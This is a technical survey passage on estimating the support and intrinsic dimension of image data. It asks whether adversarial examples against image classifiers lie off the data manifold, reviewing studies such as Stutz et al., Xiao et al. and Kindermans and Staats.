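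3. Give each training point xᵢ a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1/(νn), so that the weights sum to 1 and the total of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is as small as possible. This favours points that resemble few others, which tend to lie at the edge of the data.
4. Accept a new input x if the weighted sum of its similarities, Σαᵢk(xᵢ, x), reaches a threshold that the optimisation also determines.

With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points fall outside the region. The method is designed to find a region that holds about 95% of the probability, so it leaves out part of the support. It can also include too much, since a wide Gaussian kernel fills the gap between the two circles. A very narrow kernel leaves a small separate region around each sample. The training data contain no points from outside the support that could help in choosing the kernel width.

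### Twenty dimensions

Suppose the support is a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and we want a sample within 0.5 of every point in it. This is a modest aim, since two random points in the cube are typically 1.8 apart. Balls of radius 0.5 around the samples must then cover the cube, which has a volume of 1. Each ball has a volume of π<sup>10</sup>/10! × 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, so we need at least 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> samples, even if the balls never overlap or extend outside the cube.

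Real arrangements need far more points. A regular grid with four points along eight of the sides and five along the other twelve puts every point of the cube within 0.5 of a grid point, using about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> points. Random sampling needs even more, because the cube has about a million corners and a draw lands within 0.5 of any given corner with probability 2.3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. It takes about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> draws to have a 95% chance of a sample that close to every corner.

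The problem isn't confined to corners. Balls of radius 0.5 around 50,000 samples fill at most 0.12% of the cube, so a union-of-balls test with that radius would reject more than 99.8% of new inputs drawn from the same cube. To accept half of them, the radius would have to be at least 0.67, two thirds of the cube's side. (The previous section showed how small a share of the tube such balls fill when the support is a thin sheet.)

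### Assuming a smooth manifold

If the support is a smooth manifold of dimension d, a method can use that fact to interpolate between samples. In *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010) ask how well the best possible method performs on the hardest distribution that meets their assumptions. The manifold must be compact, have no edges, and have a reach of at least some fixed κ. The reach is the largest r such that every point less than r from the manifold has only one nearest point on it. A manifold with a large reach neither bends sharply nor comes close to touching itself. Each sample is a point chosen uniformly on the manifold plus noise at right angles to it, uniform up to a distance σ < κ.

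Under these assumptions, no method's worst-case expected Hausdorff error can shrink faster than n<sup>−2/(2+d)</sup>, and one method comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate. The proof compares a flat sheet with a copy that has a smooth bump of height γ. The limit on bending makes the bump at least about √γ wide, so it affects a share of the sheet of order γ<sup>d/2</sup>. Within that share, the bump shifts the noisy data by γ, which changes only a fraction of order γ of the data's distribution. The two data distributions therefore differ by about γ<sup>(d+2)/2</sup>. Detecting the bump reliably requires n times this difference to be at least of order one, which means γ must be at least of order n<sup>−2/(2+d)</sup>.

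The exponent depends on the dimension of the manifold but not on the number of pixels. For d = 20 it is −1/11, so halving the error takes 2,048 times as many samples and reducing it tenfold takes 10<sup>11</sup> times as many. Genovese and colleagues describe the method that nearly achieves this rate as impractical. They also give a simple method that doesn't require knowing d, but its error bound shrinks only as (log n / n)<sup>1/D</sup>, where D is the dimension of the input space. Ignoring the logarithm, halving that bound for CIFAR-10 arrays would take about 10<sup>925</sup> times as much data.

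They call the assumption about noise critical and report that other kinds of noise give quite different rates. In *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference*, Divol (2020) objects that earlier methods with the best rates require constants, such as bounds on the density, that nobody knows in practice. Divol's method chooses its scale from the data instead, but its guarantee still assumes the data lie close to a smooth manifold.

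That assumption is testable in principle. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives an algorithm that takes a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and an error ε. With high probability, it correctly reports either that the mean squared distance from the data is at most Cε for some manifold within slightly looser limits, or that this distance exceeds ε/C for every manifold within slightly stricter limits. The constant C depends only on d. In borderline cases both statements are true, so either answer is correct.

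The required sample size is enormous, even though it does not depend on the number of pixels. For data in a ball of radius 1, with V = 10, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the formula without its unspecified constants gives about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> samples for a two-dimensional surface and 10<sup>35</sup> for d = 20. These are upper bounds, so fewer samples might be enough. The bound on computing time grows exponentially with the sample size, and Fefferman and colleagues do not report running the algorithm on real data. Even a positive result would reveal little about the support, because a mean squared distance of 0.01 allows 1% of inputs to lie one unit away from the manifold.

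Practical tests exist but lack this kind of guarantee. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) repeatedly splits the data into smaller groups and approximates each group with a flat piece. The best direct evidence of a specific shape comes from very small images. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study that found 3-by-3-pixel images lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a two-dimensional surface, in nine-dimensional space.

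### Estimating the number of dimensions

Most evidence about larger images concerns the manifold's intrinsic dimension rather than its shape or position. Even the dimension is impossible to estimate without assumptions, because a long curve can wind through a square so densely that its samples look two-dimensional. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) therefore treats restrictions on the distribution as essential for any meaningful worst-case guarantee.

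The usual estimator of a surface's dimension d uses the fact that the number of samples within a small distance r of a point on the surface grows like r<sup>d</sup>. When d is large, most of a point's nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures the distances T₁ ≤ … ≤ T<sub>k</sub> from each image to its k nearest neighbours, averages ln(T<sub>k</sub>/Tⱼ) over the k − 1 closer neighbours and over all images, and takes the reciprocal. An average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20 dimensions. The method assumes independent samples and a roughly constant density within each neighbourhood.

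Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 colour values, at between 26 and 43, depending on k. They checked the method with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns 128 random numbers into an image. Fixing all but a few of those numbers limits the dimension of the resulting images. They also added noise with a known number of dimensions to CIFAR-10. The table shows their estimates for k = 3 and k = 5.

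| Images | Actual dimension | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, 8 free numbers | at most 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| GAN, 32 free numbers | at most 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| GAN, 64 free numbers | at most 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 |
| GAN, 128 free numbers | at most 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with 256-dimensional noise | at least 256 | 19.7 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with 2,560-dimensional noise | at least 2,560 | 136.1 | 196.6 |
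| CIFAR-10 | unknown | 13 | 21 |
| ImageNet | unknown | 26 | 38 |

The estimator slightly overestimates small dimensions when k is large, and greatly underestimates large ones. It gives the same estimate whether the GAN has 64 or 128 free numbers, although the GAN may not use all of them. The noise test shows the underestimation more clearly, because adding 256 dimensions of noise to CIFAR-10 raises the estimate by only about 7. The published figures for natural images are therefore better read as rough lower limits. They make it unlikely that CIFAR-10 has thousands of directions with variation as strong as the added noise, but the estimator could miss directions with weaker variation.

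Other estimators give different dimensions, and Pope and colleagues' comparison for CIFAR-10 includes estimates of 7, 11, 21 and 96. The estimator that gives 11 uses only each image's two nearest neighbours, and it gives a higher dimension for MNIST digits than for CIFAR-100 photographs.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a two-neighbour estimator to estimate the dimension of image data at about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class and about 45 for larger photographs of scenes. They note that such estimates are too low unless the number of samples is exponential in the dimension, so they should be read as lower bounds. This measurement therefore doesn't establish their statement elsewhere in the paper that natural images of a class are "only" about 20-dimensional.

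### Dimensions from diffusion models

We can estimate dimension from a diffusion model without searching for neighbours. The model learns to remove Gaussian noise from data, and gives us the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. If we add noise of standard deviation σ to data on a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, the density at a point of the manifold is roughly proportional to σ<sup>d−D</sup>. For the two circles, halving a small σ doubles the density, so d − D = −1, and since D = 2, the dimension d is 1.

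The FLIPD estimator calculates this exponent from the score. Its original proof covered only flat manifolds. In *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) call this restriction "highly unrealistic" and prove the result for curved manifolds as the noise goes to zero.

The normal-bundle method instead uses the directions of score vectors. Near the manifold, these vectors point back towards it, so the number of independent directions among them gives the codimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites score-based estimates of 66 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Pope and colleagues had estimated 7 to 13 for all of MNIST.

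The higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, trained diffusion models on 500,000 samples from artificial manifolds of known dimension. For a curved 900-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, a neighbour-based method that fits flat pieces to the data underestimated the dimension by 891, giving an estimate of about 9. The normal-bundle method overestimated it by 2,171, giving nearly the full dimension of the space. FLIPD was off by 8 on a flat version of the manifold but by 783 on the curved one, and it can return negative dimensions.

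FLIPD adds up contributions from every direction, so small errors in the learned score accumulate over the thousands of directions that lead off the manifold. Osada's alternative counts the directions in which the logarithm of the noisy density has almost no curvature. As the noise level σ shrinks, this curvature stays moderate along the manifold but grows like 1/σ² across it. The method's average error on the curved manifold was 19. Real images have no known answer to compare with, and Osada acknowledges that a well-trained model might still have the wrong curvature.

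All these methods measure the distribution the model has learned. Osada reports that generated near-copies of training images have unusually low estimated dimensions. Real images near such a copy still vary in as many dimensions as before, so a low estimate can reflect the model having memorized one image instead of the shape of the support.

Estimating the support's dimension with a diffusion model also takes an enormous number of samples. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (Seo, Jeong and Kim, 2026) studies FLIPD, a diffusion-based estimator, and shows that the quantity it estimates differs from the true dimension d by an amount of order σ² at small noise levels σ. Estimating this quantity from n samples gives a mean squared error of order 1/(nσ<sup>d</sup>) in the worst case, and no method that uses only the samples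 can improve on that rate. With d = 20 and σ = 0.1, it takes about 10<sup>20</sup> samples to bring this error down to 1, ignoring constants. Lowering σ reduces the bias but increases the number of samples needed.

### One piece or several?

A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that image data occupy separate manifolds of different dimensions. Their dimension estimates, which use the same neighbour-based method as Pope's, vary considerably between classes in most data sets, though not in the SVHN house numbers.

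Brown and colleagues give indirect evidence that the data's support is in separate pieces. Many image generators apply a continuous function to random numbers whose support is connected, and they prove that the support of the resulting images must also be connected. They then train one such generator per class and compare them with a single generator trained on the whole data set, using the same total amount of computation. They argue that if the separate generators do better, the simplest explanation is that the data's support is disconnected.

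Brown and colleagues scored the generators by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Splitting the images by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. It also improved the SVHN score from 89.8 to 83.7, but splitting at random improved it more, to 77.6, so the SVHN result is not evidence that the classes are separate. On CIFAR-100 the score worsened from 145.0 to 209.9, which they attribute to having too few images per class.

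These results show that classes are often easier to model separately, but a support whose pieces are joined by bridges of very low probability could produce the same scores. A sample of this size could not rule out such bridges, for the same reason it could not rule out the one-in-a-million source. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) simplifies the finding to disconnected supports for different classes. Brown and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the digits 1 and 7 might share a piece.

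The dimension may also vary within a piece, which their hypothesis does not cover. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) divides data into parts of different dimension using local dimension estimates from a diffusion model, so the division is only as reliable as those estimates.

### Why a generative model does not settle membership

The set of images that a good generative model can produce can still differ from the support. For a GAN, this set is called the generator's range. The range can be too large, because a continuous generator connects separate pieces of the data with images that belong to neither. It can also be too small, because a generator with 128 input numbers has a range of at most 128 dimensions. If the data have more, the range misses nearly all real images. Defences that treat the range as the data manifold are subject to both errors.

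Many generative models, including the usual variational autoencoders, have the whole input space as their support. A membership test then needs a threshold on the density, and this can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it gave house numbers from SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. The average was about 2.4 bits per colour value for SVHN and 3.5 for CIFAR-10, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is more than 3,000 bits per image, and a threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images also accepts the house numbers.

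Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie towards the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) showed that density closely tracks how well an image compresses, so plain images get high densities whatever they depict.

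*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give foreign images high densities and still almost never generate them. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and a region of low intrinsic dimension can have a very high density but a tiny volume. For example, suppose two flat pieces of unit size, one with 10 dimensions and the other with 20, are both blurred with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. If the pieces are equally probable, the 10-dimensional piece has a density about 10<sup>16</sup> times higher. Even if it had only a trillionth of the other piece's probability, its density would be about 10,000 times higher. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the density with an estimate of local dimension, so their method also faces the difficulties of estimating dimension.

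A better model would not remove the problem entirely. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out that even an exact density depends on how the data are encoded, so the choice of pixel encoding would affect which images pass a density test.

### When the support moves

Even a perfect estimate of the training support might not describe the inputs that a classifier receives in use. Suppose the two circles come from a sensor that later drifts and reports every coordinate 2% too large. The circles now have radii of 1.02 and 1.326. No new input lies in the old support, but a rule that switches from "inner" to "outer" at radius 1.15 still labels every input correctly.

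A new camera or new software for shrinking pictures can do the same to photographs, altering many pixel values slightly without changing what the pictures show. Other changes matter more, such as a new kind of object or an attacker who reacts to the classifier. The training sample contains no information about which of these changes will occur. The 99.97% figure from 10,000 fresh inputs applies only to the source of those inputs. After a change, the region that passed the check may contain any share of the new inputs, including none.

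## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

In experiments on artificial images, where researchers know the manifold exactly, ordinary adversarial examples lie off it. Adversarial examples on the manifold also exist in these experiments, but they are harder to find and become rarer as test error falls. For photographs, the manifold is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it, and their answers depend on the approximation they choose.

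### Improbable images

Song and colleagues (2017) argued in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in low-probability regions, where the classifier had little training data. They tested this with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value in an image from the ones before it, row by row. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives the probability of the whole image.

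Song and colleagues trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked a separate classifier that had 92% test accuracy. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each test image, clean or attacked, they counted the training images whose probability under the PixelCNN was no higher. If there are T of these among N training images, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for images from the same distribution as the training set. Adversarial images from all four attacks tended to have lower p-values, even though the PixelCNN was trained without using the attacks or the classifier.

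But random noise of the same maximum size also made images improbable. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 needed more than 4.5 bits per colour value (more bits mean a lower probability), compared with 175 of the clean ones. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, whereas the four attacks cut its accuracy to between 0% and 15%. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the two attacks that were hardest to detect, cut it to 6% and 0% respectively. An image's improbability is therefore a poor predictor of whether the classifier will get it wrong.

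Any model would assign the noisy images low probability. The noise took each of the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8 equally often, so encoding the noise alone takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits per colour value. Ignoring clipping at 0 and 255, any model needs at least that many bits on average to encode the noisy images, while clean test images average only 3.0.

Song and colleagues reply that the training data don't guarantee resistance to noise. They define a second classifier that guesses at random whenever an image needs 4.5 bits or more. By their calculation, it is 90.6% accurate on clean images but 11.0% on noisy ones. This example shows that the training data don't determine what a classifier does with improbable images, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are much more robust to noise than to adversarial perturbations.

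The PixelCNN also cannot show that an image is outside the support, because it gives every possible array a positive probability. Song and colleagues also used it as a defence, moving images back towards more probable ones, but an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced the defence's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured an input's distance to a manifold instead of its probability. They created FONTS, a data set of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The transformation has six parameters: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The support therefore consists of 10,000 pieces, one for each letter in each font, and each piece has at most six dimensions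 in a 784-dimensional space.

They attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method takes repeated small steps that raise the classifier's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and returns to the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image x̃, they then searched for the closest image on the manifold:

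π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂.

The program dec draws an image from the six numbers z, using the letter and font of the original image. The distance from x̃ to the manifold is ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂.

The search almost always returned the original image, so the distance was nearly equal to the size of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, because if a perturbation pointed partly along the manifold, some other point in that direction would be closer than the original image. The search kept the letter and font fixed, so the measured distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the whole support. The same letter in another font could be closer.

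Ordinary adversarial examples are almost automatically off this manifold. A finite collection of six-dimensional pieces has zero volume in 784 dimensions, so an attack that ignores the manifold would land on it only by coincidence. The right angle is also unsurprising, because a random direction has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface. A random perturbation of size 1 would therefore typically end up about 0.996 from the surface. The measurement confirms that the attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that they leave it more directly than random noise does.

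*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also notes that random vectors always have some component along a surface. It studies attacks that use a classifier to reconstruct training images, and finds that the gradient, the direction that changes the loss fastest, is often poorly aligned with the directions along a generator's range.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. Suppose the classifier has learned the task so well that the loss is constant on the manifold around x. The gradient then has no component along the manifold, so it must be perpendicular to the manifold. This argument fails near any adversarial example on the manifold, because the loss has to rise along the manifold between x and that example.

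### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues searched for such examples by running the same kind of attack on the latent variables, the numbers that dec turns into an image. They looked for a change ζ, with no entry larger than 0.3, that maximised the loss on dec(z + ζ). On FONTS, the resulting images show the same letter in the same font, with slight changes in position, slant, size or rotation. The classifiers got some of these images wrong, although such errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues had already found errors on the manifold in their experiments with concentric spheres.

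A search along the manifold can reach a different class, so the definition by Stutz and colleagues requires the original label to remain the most probable one. In FONTS, the search meets this condition by keeping the letter fixed.

They use the condition to dispute a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. In their simplified version, one feature matches the label (1 or −1) 90% of the time, and another is normally distributed around 3 when the label is 1 and around −3 when it is −1. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6. If the first feature is −1, shifting the second from 3 to −3 makes −1 by far the more probable label, so the shifted input is not an adversarial example under their definition. They acknowledge that other definitions may lead to a different conclusion. Accuracy and robustness do conflict if the original label remains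 the right answer after the shift, as in the corrupted-instance convention.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", meaning that on-manifold adversarial examples are just test errors that an attacker searches for.

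This is right in principle, because if a network assigns the wrong label by a clear margin at a point of the support, it also assigns that label throughout a small ball around the point, and the ball has positive probability. But the success rate of an on-manifold attack can be much higher than the test error. In the earlier example of the two circles, one mislabelled point was enough for attacks to succeed on 1.6% of inputs, and mislabelling a very short arc would have almost the same effect. The close relationship between test error and on-manifold success rate on FONTS is therefore an experimental result.

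Stutz and colleagues also trained networks with on-manifold adversarial examples, generating new ones throughout training. On FONTS, this lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images, and worked better than applying random transformations. It did not improve robustness to ordinary attacks. Adversarial training against ordinary attacks does improve that robustness, but it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for more data to the off-manifold noise patterns that the network has to learn in addition to the task.

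### Digits, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues repeated these experiments on EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces labelled male or female). These results are weaker evidence because nobody knows the true manifolds of these datasets.

The distance measurement on EMNIST used a flat surface to approximate the manifold near each adversarial image. This surface passed through the original image and extended in the directions of the 50 nearest neighbours. Adversarial examples again seemed to leave the surface almost at right angles. But a random perturbation of size 1 would also lie about 0.97 from a flat 50-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions. The surface can also include images that are not digits and miss real digits where the manifold curves.

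The corner pixels of EMNIST images provide more direct evidence. They are always black, so an attack that brightens one produces an image unlike any in the data. Stutz and colleagues say such images have zero probability, but the sample shows only that they are rare. Zero probability also wouldn't distinguish them from clean images, because every individual image has zero probability when the data are continuous.

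To search for on-manifold examples, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. This generative model encodes an image as a short list of latent numbers and decodes them back into an image. The attack changed these numbers and produced plausible edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Using a separate model for each class is meant to keep the label fixed, but nothing ensures that every image from the "8" model still looks like an 8. When they trained one model on all classes, even a smaller latent change of 0.1 sometimes turned an image into another class, and training on the resulting images slightly increased test error.

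The benefit of on-manifold training also shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate. It was still significant on EMNIST but mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Using known transformations such as rotation and scaling instead of a generative model restored the benefit, which suggests that poor approximation had caused the drop. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples looked unrealistic, although the attack still succeeded less often as test error fell.

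### Stronger attacks on the manifold?

Xiao and colleagues report that, on real data, on-manifold attacks are more successful than off-manifold attacks. They approximate the manifold in two ways. The first uses a generative model that takes the class label as an input, so the attacker can search the model's latent space without changing the intended label. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under PGD attacks on pixels and on latent variables.

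| Training | Data set | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Standard | ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Against pixel attacks | MNIST | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| Against pixel attacks | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Against pixel attacks | ImageNet | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Against latent attacks | MNIST | 2.11% | 96.78% |
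| Against latent attacks | CIFAR-10 | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Against latent attacks | ImageNet | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Against networks with standard training, the latent attack is stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only by two percentage points. It is much stronger against networks trained to resist pixel attacks, but those networks were not trained against latent attacks. When networks are trained against latent attacks instead, the pixel attack is stronger on all three data sets.

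The sizes of the two attacks are also not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8/255 per pixel for the pixel attack and 0.1 in latent space for the latent attack. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit based on the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that the resulting image can be far from the original. The latent attack may therefore outperform the pixel attack because it makes larger changes, not because it stays on the manifold.

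Their second approximation allows attacks of equal size. For each class, they find the directions in which the training images vary most (the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) and least. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy was 12% under attacks restricted to the top 500 directions, 22% under attacks restricted to the bottom 500, and 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. They repeated the test with 1,000 directions on an adversarially trained network and reported accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%, but their wording is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which set of directions.

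This comparison controls for size, but it tests directions of high variance, not the manifold. In the two-circles example, the points vary equally in both directions of the plane, so the top two directions span the whole plane, and a step into the gap between the circles would count as on-manifold. For CIFAR-10, 500 directions is also far more than most estimates of the intrinsic dimension.

*GeoDetect* (2026) also uses directions of variance, but finds a different pattern in embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model CLIP uses to represent images. Embeddings of adversarial images lie more along directions in which clean embeddings rarely vary than embeddings of clean images do. This is evidence about how CLIP represents images, but an image can have an unusual embedding without being far from other images in pixel space.

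Xiao and colleagues also study a case where the manifold is known: the data have a Gaussian distribution on a flat subspace. The loss is the negative log-density of the data, so it becomes infinite when an attack leaves the subspace but rises only by a finite amount when the attack stays on it. This explains why an attacker who can move in any direction would prefer to leave the manifold, but it gives no reason to expect on-manifold attacks to be stronger.

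The analysis is more informative about adversarial training. In a modified version of the training problem, Xiao and colleagues show that it multiplies the variance λ that the model learns for each direction by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where a larger L means a weaker attack. With L = 1, a direction with variance 100 grows by 2%, while one with variance 1 grows by a factor of 2.6. Adversarial training therefore prepares the model mainly for changes in directions where the data hardly vary, and much less for changes along the manifold. This fits the poor results of pixel-trained networks against latent attacks.

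### Recomputing the right answer

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoid approximating the manifold or the labels by using a synthetic data set, Squiggles. It consists of 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves, and the task is to classify whether a curve crosses itself. A program turns latent numbers into 100 points on a curve and draws the image from them, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in the 3,600-dimensional pixel space. The program can also check whether the curve crosses itself after any change to the latent numbers.

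Kindermans and Staats criticise the experiments by Stutz and colleagues for assuming that each class has its own separate manifold. A handwritten 1 and a 7 can look the same, and separate manifolds leave out the boundary between classes, where the hardest images are. In Squiggles, both classes instead lie on one continuous manifold, so Kindermans and Staats can estimate how far any image is from the true boundary.

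They trained a network on 66 million images and reached 98.75% test accuracy. They then attacked it in latent space with nine limits on the size of the change, recomputing the right answer each time. The most effective limit reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes were less effective because they often changed the right answer or made the curve easier to classify. A barely visible change to the pixels, with an ℓ2 norm of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

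The on-manifold errors were also easier to understand. An estimated 53% of the network's ordinary test errors lay very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. On-manifold adversarial errors tended to be closer to the boundary than typical images but farther from it than ordinary test errors, and they often looked ambiguous to people. Pixel attacks succeeded on almost any image, even those that were easy to classify.

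Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels adds directions off the manifold, while the curves still depend on the same 100 points. Test accuracy rose to 99.59% and accuracy under the best on-manifold attack to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

Kindermans and Staats also tried to bring the attacked images onto the manifold by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels during training. This raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. They argue that a perturbation of size 0.15 is well within the region the noise fills, and conclude that going off the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. But their noise typically has size 4.8, and in 3,600 dimensions it almost never falls below 4.6, so the noisy training images practically never come within 0.15 of a clean image. The network must have generalised inwards from the noisy images, so including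 the attacked images in the training region can't fully explain the gain in accuracy.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the question of where an unrestricted attack ends up from the question of how well an attack does when it must stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues answer the first for FONTS, and Xiao and colleagues mainly address the second. An unrestricted attack can leave the manifold even if there are many errors on it, because leaving is easier.

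On the second question, the results of Xiao and colleagues and Kindermans and Staats still differ widely. A latent attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 3.41% on CIFAR-10, but only to 94.8% on Squiggles. One reason may be that Squiggles has more than a thousand times as many training images. A network trained on only about 33,000 Squiggles images had a test accuracy of 89.35%. The link between test error and on-manifold errors on FONTS suggests that on-manifold attacks would also succeed more often against this network.

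Another reason is that the papers treat labels differently. Kindermans and Staats don't count an attack as successful if it changes the correct label and the network's prediction changes to match. Xiao and colleagues rely on the generator to preserve the class, so if a generated "frog" no longer looks like a frog, labeling it as something else still counts as an error. The generator may also produce images outside the true manifold. Without human labels for the generated images and a comparison at equal image distance, we can't use the 3.41% figure to determine how vulnerable the network is on the real CIFAR-10 manifold.

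### Diffusion models as the stand-in

Diffusion models might measure distance to the manifold better, because the score depends on that distance. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows that for data on a flat subspace, the score splits into a part along the subspace and a part that points straight back towards it. The length of the second part is the distance to the subspace divided by the variance of the added noise. For a point 0.1 away and a variance of 0.01, this length is 10, and multiplying it by the variance recovers the distance.

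*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses how the score changes from point to point to distinguish directions along a curved manifold from directions off it. This was accurate enough to move perturbed images back towards the manifold during image generation. Applying the method to adversarial images would also require a comparison with random noise of the same size, for the reason FONTS illustrates. Small errors in the learned score would affect the result too, as they do when estimating dimension.

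Noisy data have a positive density everywhere, so *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) defines the manifold as the set of points where the density reaches a threshold. Whether an image is on the manifold then depends on the threshold and the noise level, much as with the PixelCNN.

Running an image through a diffusion model does not reliably find the nearest point on the manifold. If a clean image is on the manifold and an attack moves it by some distance, the manifold point nearest the attacked image is at most twice that distance from the clean one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured where images end up after a diffusion model adds noise and removes it again. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their ℓ2 distance from the clean image was four to five times the size of the perturbation ball. The model had therefore produced a different image instead of undoing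 the perturbation.

Diffusion models can also generate adversarial images directly. *NatADiff* (2025) steers generation towards the region between the true class and the attacker's target class. The resulting images form clusters between the two classes in the internal features of the classifier that guided the attack. Such images may be close to the manifold, but the label condition is hardest to check there because an image between two classes may no longer have a clear correct label.

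## Why can a classifier be right on the support and wrong just beside it?

The simplest explanation is that training leaves a classifier's behaviour unchanged in directions where the data never varies. This is exactly true of a linear classifier. Suppose each input has 1,001 coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 1,000 are always zero. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and picks a class from the sign of the total.

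Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its coordinate in the training examples. The unused coordinates are always zero, so their weights keep their random starting values. If these have a standard deviation of 0.316, they form a vector of length about 10. Suppose training brings the useful weight to 1. The classifier is then right on every input the source can produce, but the distance from either class to the decision boundary is only

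1/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.0995,

although the classes are 2 apart. An attacker can reach the boundary by changing each unused coordinate by about 0.004, with the signs chosen to match the leftover weights. Random noise does almost nothing, because a random step of length 0.1 typically changes the total by 0.03, and changing the label takes a change of 1.

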